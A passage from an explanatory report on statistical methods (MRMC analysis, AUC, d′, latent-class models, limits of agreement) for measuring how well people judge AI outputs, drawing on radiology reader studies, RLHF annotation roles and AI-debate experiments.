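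4. Find the power from λ, and keep the combinations that reach at least 80%.
5. Choose the cheapest of these, counting the cost of evaluators, judgments and reference labels.

*K*₀ is the number of cases in the pilot, and the factor *K*₀/*K* adjusts the error terms for the size of the new study. The power is the probability that an *F* statistic exceeds its usual 5% cut-off when its distribution is shifted by λ. The numerator has 1 degree of freedom, and the denominator has:

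$$df = \frac{(J-1)\,D^2}{\left(\sigma^2_{\tau R} + \frac{K_0}{K}\left[\text{Var} - \text{Cov1} - \max(\text{Cov2} - \text{Cov3},\, 0)\right]\right)^2}$$

Hillis and Schartz's free program does these calculations. They used the aortic dissection study as a pilot, and looked for designs with 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 in AUC:

| Readers | Patients | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | – |
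| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 7 | 148 | 2,072 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |

Studies with five to eight readers need about the same total number of readings, so the choice within that range depends on whether readers or patients are harder to find. With three readers, the formulas give a power of only about 62% even with unlimited patients, because three readers are too few to estimate how much readers vary. Hillis and Schartz recommend using at least four readers if the conclusions are to apply to other readers, and treating readers as fixed if there are fewer than four.

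The difference to plan for is harder to choose. *Sample size estimation*, an online textbook chapter, considers using either the difference observed in the pilot or a "best-case" value near the top of its confidence interval. For the aortic dissection data, these are 0.044 and 0.088. The chapter finds that a study with 10 readers would need 163 patients to detect a difference of 0.044. Planning for 0.088 would reduce this to about 35, but that smaller study would have only about a 29% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.044. Hillis and Schartz's advice to start from the smallest difference that matters is safer because it doesn't depend on the pilot's estimate of the difference.

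The variance estimates are also uncertain. In *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods*, Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum found that power estimates were close to the truth on average, but called for more research on how much those estimates vary. The paper also stresses that the pilot should resemble the planned study in conditions, cases and reader expertise. A pilot in which a company's engineers judge the outputs could be a poor guide to a study with crowd workers.

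With five evaluators, the true value of MS(TR) could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate, so the calculation is worth repeating with a larger σ²<sub>τR</sub>. If σ²<sub>τR</sub> in the example were 0.0005 instead of 0.000125, five evaluators and 500 answers would give a standard error of 0.0179 instead of 0.0130. Ten evaluators would reduce it to 0.0145, which might justify hiring more people in case the variance is that large.

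Without a pilot, researchers can make a rough plan from cautious guesses. In an example from Hillis and Schartz, the average AUC is at least 0.85 and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 0.06. The researcher expects most readers' true differences to fall within a range of 0.06, which implies a σ²<sub>τR</sub> of about 0.0001. With cautious guesses for the correlations (0.35 for Cov1, and a difference of 0.05 between those for Cov2 and Cov3), six readers would need 172 cases. Guessing is easier in radiology, which has some published values, but Hillis and Schartz complain that even there researchers rarely publish all their estimates. Researchers who evaluate AI outputs could make later studies easier to plan by publishing theirs.

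## What can be measured when no answer is known to be correct?

An AUC or a d′ compares an evaluator's judgments with reference labels, but many judgments of AI outputs have no reference label. A researcher's options depend on why the label is missing.

Sometimes a correct answer exists but takes a lot of work to find. A pharmacist can check whether a chatbot recommended a safe dose of a drug, for example, but may need an hour to do it. In other cases, people dispute whether an output breaks a written rule. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes a rule that DeepMind gave its evaluators, "Do not offer financial advice". An answer that explains how index funds work may break this rule, and whoever wrote the rule would have to decide. Other questions are matters of taste or value, such as whether a joke is offensive. Researchers cannot find a correct answer to these questions,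 but they can measure how many people hold each view.

### Labels from expert panels

Medicine often uses a panel of experts when no test can settle a diagnosis. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025), in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, reviewed 318 studies that did this. The median panel had three members, and panels reached their decisions in different ways:

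| How the panel decided | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Experts judged separately, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combined their answers | 33% |
| Experts discussed every case | 27% |
| Experts judged separately, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed | 11% |
| Experts judged separately, and another expert settled disagreements | 8% |
| Unclear | 21% |

The choice can change the labels, and *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021) found that it affects how reproducible they are. Only about 5% of the studies recorded how certain the experts were. Kellerhuis and colleagues warn that forcing a yes-or-no answer hides this uncertainty and can bias estimates of accuracy.

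A panel's labels are also circular if the panel and the evaluators have the same blind spots. Suppose 100 of 200 outputs are harmful. The panel misses 20 of these and wrongly flags nothing, and the same is true of an evaluator. The evaluator's measured performance depends on whether they missed the same 20:

| | True rate | Measured, if the misses are unrelated | Measured, if the misses are the same |
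|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 13% | 0% |

If the evaluator's misses are unrelated to the panel's, the evaluator catches 16 harmful outputs that the panel missed, and these count as false alarms. If both miss the same outputs, the evaluator appears to make no errors.

A comparison between two conditions is often safer, because the panel's mistakes affect both. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (2015) found strong bias in the difference between two tests only when the errors of one test, but not the other, were closely related to the reference's errors. This could easily happen in the earlier example of evaluators who see an LLM judge's comments, if the panel read the comments too. The panel and the evaluators might then miss the same 20 outputs when the evaluators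 could see the comments. The measured hit rate would rise from 80% to 100% even if the comments did not help anyone find more harmful outputs.

The company could avoid this by hiding the comments from the panel. In 18% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, the panel saw the result of the test being evaluated.

### Cases with known faults

A researcher can also create cases with known labels by changing a date, a dose or a reasoning step in a sound answer. Peh and colleagues' test of AI-assisted work, described earlier, uses planted errors of this kind. The label for a planted error doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the researcher can plant enough errors to get a usable d′.

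The result applies only to the kinds of faults the researcher planted, which may be easier to notice than the mistakes a model makes by itself. The unaltered answers can also contain faults that nobody has noticed. If 5 of 50 do, an evaluator who finds every fault will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 10%.

Planting faults works for factual errors and clear rule violations. It helps little with disputed violations, because the researcher would have to settle the dispute before assigning the label.

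### Inferring the truth from the pattern of answers

Latent-class models estimate evaluators' accuracy without reference labels. The analyst assumes that each output belongs to one of two hidden classes, good or bad, and finds the hit rates and false-alarm rates that best explain the pattern of answers. Researchers who combine labels from several annotators often use a version that Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

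Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give the basic formula for medical tests. For *J* evaluators, with $t_j = 1$ if evaluator *j* flags an output and 0 otherwise, it becomes:

$$P(t_1, \ldots, t_J) = \pi \prod_{j=1}^{J} H_j^{t_j}(1-H_j)^{1-t_j} + (1-\pi)\prod_{j=1}^{J} F_j^{t_j}(1-F_j)^{1-t_j}$$

Here π is the share of bad outputs, and $H_j$ and $F_j$ are the evaluator's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Three evaluators can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns (π and two rates for each evaluator), so three evaluators are just enough. The analyst must also assume that evaluators are better than chance, or there is no way to tell which class is the bad one.

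Multiplying the rates is valid only if evaluators' errors are independent within each class. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are bad, but half of the bad ones contain a fault that no evaluator recognises. Evaluators flag these at the same 5% rate as good outputs, and they flag the other 100 bad outputs 90% of the time. With enough data, the model would give these estimates:

| | Truth | Model's estimate |
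|---|---|---|
| Share of bad outputs | 20% | 10% |
| Hit rate | 48% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |

The model would fit the answers perfectly, because they look exactly like answers to 100 bad outputs and 900 good ones.

Independent errors are also rare in medicine. For example, children with more tuberculosis bacteria are more likely to test positive on all three standard microbiological tests. Evaluators' errors are probably related in a similar way, because blatant faults are easier for everyone to notice than subtle ones.

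Okkaoglu and colleagues simulated studies with four or five tests, some of which had related errors. Adding terms to the model for the pairs with related errors gave much better estimates than assuming independence. But researchers often don't know which pairs these are, and common checks of the model's fit don't reliably identify them. When Okkaoglu and colleagues included every pair and let the software shrink the unimportant terms, the model often failed to converge if the relationships were complex. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) also notes that it isn't always clear whether tests have related errors.

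On matters of taste, the model will still divide the outputs into two classes and estimate an error rate for each evaluator. If most evaluators share one sense of humour and a few have another, the model may count the minority's differences in taste as errors.

### Comparing average scores

Average scores and win rates can be computed without a reference label, so they can still serve as the figure of merit. *Three-way Mixed Effect ANOVA to Estimate MRMC Limits of Agreement* (Wen and Gallas, 2021) uses the same ANOVA terms as the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method but applies them to readers' measurements instead of pseudovalues.

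Let *m* stand for the condition, *R* for the evaluator, *C* for the case and ε for the residual. In a fully crossed study with *J* evaluators and *K* cases, the variance of the difference between the two conditions' averages is:

$$\text{Var} = 2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{mR}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mC}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{JK}\right)$$

These are the same three sources of variation as in the earlier comparison of models A and B. The variance components were given there, but an analyst can estimate them from the scores.

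Suppose three evaluators score the answers of models A and B to four prompts, from 1 to 10. The table shows A's score minus B's:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Evaluator 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Evaluator 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

The evaluators' averages differ from the overall average of 1.5 by 1, 0 and −1. Their mean square is the sum of the squared differences, multiplied by the number of prompts and divided by two degrees of freedom, or 4 × 2/2 = 4. The same calculation for the prompts gives 3 × 5/3 = 5. The remaining variation has a sum of squares of 6 and six degrees of freedom, so its mean square is 1.

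| Source | Mean square | Variance component | Contribution to the variance of the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 4 | (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75 | 0.75/3 = 0.25 |
| Prompts | 5 | (5 − 1)/3 = 1.33 | 1.33/4 = 0.33 |
| Residual | 1 | 1 | 1/12 = 0.08 |

These components are for differences between two scores, so each already includes the formula's factor of 2. The total variance is 0.67, so the standard error is 0.82. With Hillis's degrees of freedom (8 here), the 95% interval for A's advantage runs from about −0.4 to 3.4.

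To get a win rate, the analyst replaces each gap with 1 if A wins, 0 if B wins and ½ for a tie, then repeats the calculation.

Radiology studies sometimes use both kinds of measure. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* (2026), eight radiologists rated how likely patients were to have significant cancer, and the study compared AUCs for three versions of the scan. It also collected ratings of image quality, which have no correct answer, and analysed those with a mixed-effects model.

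Averaging ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Visual grading characteristics (VGC) analysis, a method from radiology, uses only the order of the ratings. It draws a curve like an ROC curve, but with the two conditions in place of good and bad cases. The area under the curve is the chance that a random rating under one condition is higher than a random rating under the other, counting ties as half. *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by Comparison with Gold Standard ROC Software* (2021) reports simulations with one reader and few cases in which the confidence intervals were too narrow when the software joined the points with straight lines and too wide when it fitted a smooth curve.

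Like agreement statistics, none of these measures can detect a preference that all the evaluators share.

### How far apart can two scores be?

A company may also want to know how much an individual score would change if a different person gave it. It can estimate this with the limits of agreement, which are the average difference between two scores, plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the individual differences. About 95% of differences should fall between these limits. A larger study narrows the confidence interval for the average difference but not the limits of agreement, because the limits describe the spread of individual differences.

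Wen and Gallas distinguish four comparisons, depending on whether the evaluator and the condition each stay the same. The table applies their formulas to an invented study in which people use two interfaces to score the same answers from 1 to 10, and the average score is the same on both. The variance components are 0.30 for evaluators, 0.40 for evaluator-by-case, 0.05 for condition-by-evaluator, 0.25 for condition-by-case and 0.30 for the residual.

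| Two scores for the same answer | Variance of the difference | Value | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same evaluator, same interface | 2σ²<sub>ε</sub> | 0.6 | ±1.5 |
| Same evaluator, different interfaces | 2(σ²<sub>mR</sub> + σ²<sub>mC</sub> + σ²<sub>ε</sub>) | 1.2 | ±2.1 |
| Different evaluators, same interface | 2(σ²<sub>R</sub> + σ²<sub>RC</sub> + σ²<sub>mR</sub> + σ²<sub>ε</sub>) | 2.1 | ±2.8 |
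| Different evaluators, different interfaces | 2(σ²<sub>R</sub> + σ²<sub>RC</sub> + σ²<sub>mR</sub> + σ²<sub>mC</sub> + σ²<sub>ε</sub>) | 2.6 | ±3.2 |

Changing the evaluator matters more here than changing the interface. The first row is a baseline for the second because half of the variance in the second row comes from evaluators' own inconsistency rather than from the interfaces. Estimating this baseline requires at least some evaluators to score the same answers twice on the same interface. *Assessing observer agreement in studies involving replicated binary observations* (2007) uses a similar baseline for yes-or-no judgments. It compares how often two observers' judgments differ to how often one observer's repeated judgments differ.

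The 2021 method requires a fully crossed study and does not include a significance test. Wen and Gallas (2023), in *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs*, extended it to studies in which some evaluators skip some cases. (Their formula for the last row of the table omits the 2 in front of the residual variance, but the 2021 version is correct.)

For yes-or-no judgments, an analyst can score each judgment 1 if it matches a comparison label and 0 otherwise. The average of an evaluator's scores is their rate of agreement with the labels. An MRMC analysis estimates how much that rate, or the difference in it between two conditions, would vary with other evaluators and cases. The FDA's iMRMC package handles such data and differences between scores, even if some judgments are missing.

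The meaning of the rate depends on the comparison label. In *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system* (2025), adjudicators checked pathologists' diagnoses from 2,032 cases. Accuracy was 92.61% with a microscope and 92.00% on a screen. The lower confidence limit for the difference was −1.59 percentage points, within the 4-point margin set in advance, so the screen was considered not meaningfully worse. If the comparison label comes from an AI or another evaluator instead, the same calculation measures agreement, and the evaluator's answer and the label may both be wrong.

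### The same average from different labels

The rate of agreement can stay stable even when many individual labels change. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, studied how often an AI's decisions matched those of five readers who marked cell nuclei in breast cancer images. The AI made one yes-or-no decision about each of 1,144 locations on slides from five patients. The readers had labelled the images once without help and once with suggestions from a different algorithm.

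The readers' labels agreed with the AI 54.7% of the time, both with and without suggestions. The difference was 0.06 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2.3 to 2.4 points in the iMRMC analysis. But among the 5,188 pairs of labels that a reader gave to the same location under both conditions, 19.6% had one label that agreed with the AI and one that did not. In 515 pairs, only the label given with suggestions agreed, and in 503, only the label given without them did, so the changes almost cancelled out.

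It isn't clear how many of these switches the suggestions caused. The unassisted labelling always came first, so the readers had more experience the second time. The analysis also has no repeated labels under the same condition, so it cannot show how often the readers would have changed their minds anyway.

Olayinka also estimated how often the AI would agree with a new reader similar to these five. The estimate depended heavily on the assumptions. It was about 53% under one model and about 58% under another, and it ranged from 41% to 65% in further variations. Some left out one patient's slide, and others changed the assumed relationship between the AI's decisions and the reader's. An ordinary confidence interval would not include this uncertainty.

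The difference between the two conditions was usually more stable than the level of agreement. The main exception in Olayinka's simulations was when the relationship between the AI's decisions and the readers' labels differed between the two conditions. The estimated difference was then off by more than 2 percentage points, and the 95% intervals never contained the true value. The panel that read the LLM judge's comments would create the same kind of problem.

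Agreement also depended on the mix of cases. Without suggestions, readers agreed with the AI at 87% of the locations where it answered yes but only 19% of those where it answered no. The AI answered yes at 52% of locations. If that share had been 80% and nothing else had changed, overall agreement would have been about 73%.

### Is disagreement error or opinion?

All of these methods can estimate how much evaluators differ, but whether the differences are mistakes depends on why a company asked people in the first place. Coyne describes three roles for the people who label data for RLHF. They can extend the developer's own judgment to more cases, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Evidence can concern either facts or a community's views, which makes four situations:

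| Role | Coyne's example | What disagreement means | Whom to recruit | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Someone has misjudged what the developer wants | People who judge as the developer would | Usually a single label |
| Evidence about facts | Is this advice on medication dosage correct? | Someone is wrong | People with relevant knowledge | Usually a single label |
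| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | The community is divided | A representative sample | The share holding each view |
| Authority | Should a chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | The public's representatives disagree | A random, representative group | A rule that needs a moral justification |

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, is Coyne's clearest example of extension. The paper says the researchers were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic instead mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and did not filter the workers by agreement.

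Under extension, the developer's decisions can serve as reference labels, so a researcher can calculate d′ and AUC even for a question of style. These statistics measure how well evaluators apply the developer's standard, not whether the standard is good. The same is true of a disputed rule once its author has judged enough examples.

Questions about a community's views can have reference labels too, depending on how they are worded. "Do you find this offensive?" has no wrong answer, but a large survey can supply the correct answer to "Would most people here find this offensive?"

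If the aim is to measure the views themselves, the variation between evaluators is part of the result. Adding evaluators makes the estimate of that variation more precise but does not reduce it. A majority vote discards the variation, and its outcome can change from panel to panel. Suppose 30% of the public finds a joke offensive. The majority of a randomly chosen panel would call it offensive about 22% of the time with three people and about 16% of the time with five. Neither label would show the share of people who object.

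Coyne therefore advises against using agreement statistics such as kappa and alpha to validate evaluators who represent the public. It would also be inconsistent to recruit a representative group and then remove people for disagreeing with the developer.

But people can also disagree on a question of value because some click carelessly or because they interpret the question differently. Repeated judgments can help separate careless inconsistency from a stable view. Coyne points out that when InstructGPT's labellers had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", they could have applied company policy, community standards or their own standards. Coyne suggests that unclear instructions may partly explain why agreement in RLHF is often low. Low agreement is therefore a reason to check whether the question was clear before treating the answers as a survey of opinion.

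The case for keeping disagreement is strongest when a minority bears most of the harm, because an average or a majority vote can hide its objections. Gordon and colleagues argue that no classifier can satisfy everyone, so "we have to make a choice". Their 2022 method, jury learning, predicts how each annotator would label a new comment and lets whoever runs the system choose which groups sit on the "jury" and in what proportions.

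A chatbot must still either tell the joke or not, and a full record of everyone's opinion does not settle which. Suppose 20% of a majority group and 70% of a minority group find the joke offensive, and the minority is a tenth of the population. If the developer's rule is to withhold jokes that more than 40% of people find offensive, the decision depends on how the groups count:

| How the groups count | Share who object | Decision |
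|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the population | 25% | Tell the joke |
| Equally | 45% | Withhold it |
| Only the group that objects most | 70% | Withhold it |

An MRMC analysis can estimate how much each of these percentages would change with different evaluators from the same groups, but it cannot determine which row to use. The developer therefore has to state which population the evaluators represent and what rule turns their answers into a decision.

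## Have such studies been run on people who judge AI output?

Such studies have been run in radiology, where radiologists have judged AI-generated images and diagnoses in crossed designs. Other experiments have tested how well people judge AI answers when the researchers know which are right. But searches found no Obuchowski-Rockette (OR) or Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz (DBM) analysis of RLHF labels or of people's ratings of language models. A less thorough search found none of red-team judgments. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators, so anyone planning such a study would have to guess it.

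### Radiologists judging AI output

*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the full design. For each of 320 patients with a chest disease, two image models each made two fake X-rays. One fake used only a text description of the findings, and the other also used a healthy person's X-ray as a starting point. Four radiologists judged all 1,600 images, real and fake, in random order.

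They recognised 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone and 34.0% of those based on a healthy X-ray, or 45.0% overall. They wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real images. Using that false-alarm rate for both types of fake gives a pooled d′ of about 1.59 for the text-only fakes and 1.02 for the others.

Wang and colleagues used a mixed model with random effects for readers and patients. The model allows radiologists to differ in how suspicious they are, but assumes that using a healthy X-ray makes the fakes harder to spot by the same amount for everyone. The Obuchowski-Rockette method would estimate how much this effect varies between readers. Because the mixed model leaves out that variation, its 95% interval for the odds ratio between the two kinds of fake (0.23 to 0.30) may be too narrow for conclusions about radiologists in general.

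The AuntMinnie news article *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which 10 readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions from a language model. GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions, was right 76% of the time, and GPT-4o, working from the images, was right 27% of the time. When the model gave a better rationale, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In signal detection terms, better rationales made readers more lenient. They may also have made readers worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, because the odds of accepting a correct suggestion rose less, by a factor of about 1.27. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

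In other studies, doctors rate AI-written reports. In one study covered by the review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers accepted 70.5% of AI-drafted chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Each figure is based on 8,580 ratings. If the ratings were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points. But the same readers gave repeated ratings, as the review warns, so that interval could be badly wrong.

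The result can also depend on which doctors do the rating. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians rated the conclusions of 200 CT reports. The four radiologists who had written the originals slightly preferred their own conclusions to those of a custom AI model (p = 0.07), while three other radiologists had no preference. With so few people in each group, the difference could easily be due to the individuals chosen.

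### Doctors working with AI assistance

Medical researchers have used OR and DBM to study doctors who receive help from AI. These studies are the medical counterpart of the earlier example with an LLM judge's comments.

The chest X-ray study in the table below involves the most judging of AI output, because the radiologist corrected a report the AI had drafted for each case. Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues published it in *Radiology* in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. The other two are *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, which is about a narrowed heart valve, and a breast ultrasound study by Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*.

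| | Chest X-ray reports | Aortic stenosis | Breast ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 5 radiologists | 5 cardiologists from one hospital | 6 radiologists |
| Cases | 758, of which 258 were checked for factual accuracy | 200, half with severe disease | 258, half with cancer |
| Design | All cases without AI, then with it | Each case with and without AI, in two sessions four weeks apart | All cases without AI, then with it two weeks later |
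| Analysis of accuracy | McNemar test | DBM | OR |
| Accuracy without and with AI | Hit rate for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest): 84.3%, 90.8% | AUC: 0.865, 0.883 | AUC: 0.921, 0.953 |
| 95% interval for the gain | Not given in the news report | −0.001 to 0.037 | 0.013 to 0.050 |

The McNemar test compares paired yes-or-no results but does not account for differences between readers. The chest X-ray result is therefore weaker evidence about other radiologists than an MRMC analysis would provide.

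Two chest specialists scored the chest X-ray reports for agreement and quality, and both scores rose slightly with the AI drafts. Some of the extra agreement may have come from radiologists copying the drafts. For one image, three of the five radiologists originally reported a nodule. After seeing a draft that mentioned "granulomatous calcifications", four of the five used that term.

In the aortic stenosis study, the AI identified all 100 severe cases, but no cardiologist consistently followed its advice. The cardiologists' average gain in AUC with the AI was 0.018 (p = 0.064). In an exploratory analysis, the researchers left out the one cardiologist whose accuracy worsened, and the gain rose to 0.028 (p = 0.005). If the readers represent cardiologists in general, the excluded cardiologist represents others who would also do worse with the AI. Removing someone because of their result makes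 the AI look more reliably helpful than it was.

The published averages imply that this cardiologist had an unassisted AUC of about 0.86, the same as the others' average, and an unassisted hit rate of about 86%, compared with 78% for the others. The paper nevertheless describes both as low, and suggests that the cardiologist was resistant to change.

**Shifts in strictness.** In the breast ultrasound study, the AUC improved significantly but the average hit rate and false-alarm rate did not. One likely reason is that the AI changed readers' strictness in different directions. The values of d′ and *c* here follow from the published rates for two of the readers:

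| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1, without AI | 90.7% | 24.8% | 2.00 | −0.32 |
| Reader 1, with AI | 96.9% | 36.4% | 2.21 | −0.76 |
| Reader 2, without AI | 96.9% | 48.1% | 1.91 | −0.91 |
| Reader 2, with AI | 94.6% | 27.1% | 2.22 | −0.50 |

Both readers became somewhat better at telling cancers from benign lesions. But Reader 1 flagged more patients than before and Reader 2 flagged fewer, so the changes in their false-alarm rates largely cancelled out.

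The average gain also hides harm in the cases that the AI got wrong. On these 33 cases, the six readers made 90 correct decisions out of 198 without the AI and 71 out of 198 with it. An LLM judge's comments could mislead evaluators in the same way, so a study of such comments should report results separately for the cases where the LLM judge is wrong.

All three studies had commercial ties. The makers of the AI sponsored the aortic stenosis study and employed some of the breast ultrasound study's authors. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that the chest X-ray study's corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the developer.

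### An AI audiologist scored by people

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with 17 human audiologists on 58 cases. For each case, the AI and one of the audiologists separately interviewed the same AI-simulated patient. Two of four raters then scored each transcript without knowing who had conducted the interview. The AI averaged 4.30 on a five-point scale and the audiologists averaged 2.96.

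Li and colleagues averaged the two raters' scores and ran a paired t-test on the 58 cases, which gave a difference of 1.35 points between the AI and the humans (95% interval 1.15 to 1.54). This interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of cases but not from the choice of raters. The raters differed considerably, with a single-rater intraclass correlation of 0.57. One rater scored the AI 0.64 points higher than the humans, and another 2.34 points higher.

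When Li and colleagues left out each rater in turn, the AI's lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points, so it didn't depend on any single rater. But this check doesn't estimate how much the lead would vary with four new raters. If the two middle raters each favoured the AI by about 1.3 points, as the overall average implies, an interval based on the four raters' differences would run from about 0.3 to 2.5. The AI would still be ahead, but the size of its lead would be very uncertain.

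That calculation is rough because the rater with the largest difference scored only Chinese consultations, and the other raters also saw a bigger gap in Chinese than in English. An MRMC analysis of the average scores would combine the uncertainty from raters and cases in one interval. It would need to account for which pair of raters scored each transcript, and it would need more raters, preferably ones who could score both languages.

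The 17 audiologists are also a sample, and a different 17 might have done better or worse. Each supplied only a few of the consultations. A mixed model could include audiologists as a further random effect if the data identify who conducted each consultation.

Li and colleagues developed the AI's instructions using the same 21-item rubric that the raters used, but the human audiologists never saw the rubric. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the comparison partly circular. More raters would not solve this problem, because it lies in the scoring criteria.

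### People judging AI arguments

AI safety researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Experiments often compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for a single answer that may be wrong.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked. Participants were right 70.1% of the time across 448 debate sessions and 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions.

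The study has evaluators, cases, conditions and reference labels, but it is far from fully crossed. Participants completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies each. At least some of the published tests ignore this structure. Participants with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Treating all 459 sessions as independent gives the reported test statistic, z = −4.21.

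Accounting for people and claims could make the result more or less certain, depending on how much the benefit of debate varied from person to person and from claim to claim. Rahman and colleagues also fitted mixed-effects models to study the role of prior beliefs.

Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, so a larger version of the study could calculate an AUC for each person. However, a session took about 11 minutes, whereas the breast radiologists typically spent three to six seconds on an image. At that rate, one person would need about 44 hours to judge all 121 claims under both conditions. Dividing the people and claims into four groups would reduce this to about 11 hours per person.

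In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people each judged only one question about science or technology, before and after hearing the AI's arguments. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and changed from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test for these changes and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. For people who discussed their answers in groups, they used versions of the tests that treat each group as a cluster. But with one judgment per person, the data cannot separate the judge's skill from the question's difficulty. The test for people who judged alone also does not account for many of them having questions on the same ten topics.

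The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than the p-value suggests. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50% accuracy, and the debate group started below that. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, which gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%. Final accuracy was about 9 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, with an interval of about −6 to 24 points.

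### Problems with medical reader studies

Medical studies often use the right statistical method but leave out information that readers of the paper need to judge the result. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* reviewed 51 studies, most of them with fewer than ten readers:

| Problem | Studies |
|---|---|
| Did not say whether readers knew how common the disease was in the test set | 28 (55%) |
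| Showed no ROC curve | 21 (41%) |
| Gave no results for individual readers | 13 (25%) |
| Said they had trained readers to use the rating scale | 6 (12%) |
| Described how the ratings were distributed | 3 (6%) |

The review also found that researchers often explained away results in which the AUC had not changed significantly. Some suggested the study was too small, and others presented the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the two methods were equivalent, which a small study with a wide confidence interval cannot establish. The 51 studies date from 2010 to 2012, so reporting may have improved since.

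**Enriched case sets.** Two thirds of the studies in the review selected cases by criteria beyond the disease, such as difficulty, and only about half of these fully explained how. Kwon and colleagues used equal numbers of cancers and benign lesions, and told the readers this. When they used the AI, the readers flagged 96.3% of cancers and 28.4% of benign lesions. At that proportion of cancers, about 77% of flagged patients would have cancer. If one patient in 100 had cancer and the readers behaved the same way, about 3% of flagged patients would have cancer.

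The cardiologists' cases may have been unusually clear, because the researchers replaced eight echocardiograms whose image quality was too poor for the expert panel to settle the diagnosis. A study of AI outputs would have the same problem if it dropped every answer on which experts disagreed.

In Hong's laboratory study of chest X-rays, AI drafts reduced average reading time by 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports a 15.5% gain in documentation efficiency when radiologists used AI drafts in their ordinary work. The tools and measures differed, so the laboratory setting may explain only part of the gap.

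Kwon and colleagues report that the median reading time halved, from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds. But only one of the six readers' medians fell by more than a second. The readers also looked at still images, whereas a real breast ultrasound takes 10 to 15 minutes and involves moving the probe and writing a report.

Behaviour can also change as people get used to a tool. In another study of five radiologists, they approved a growing share of AI drafts without changes over time, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers interpreted this as growing confidence, but it could also mean the radiologists were checking less carefully. Counting the errors they missed would help distinguish the two.

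### What a randomised trial adds

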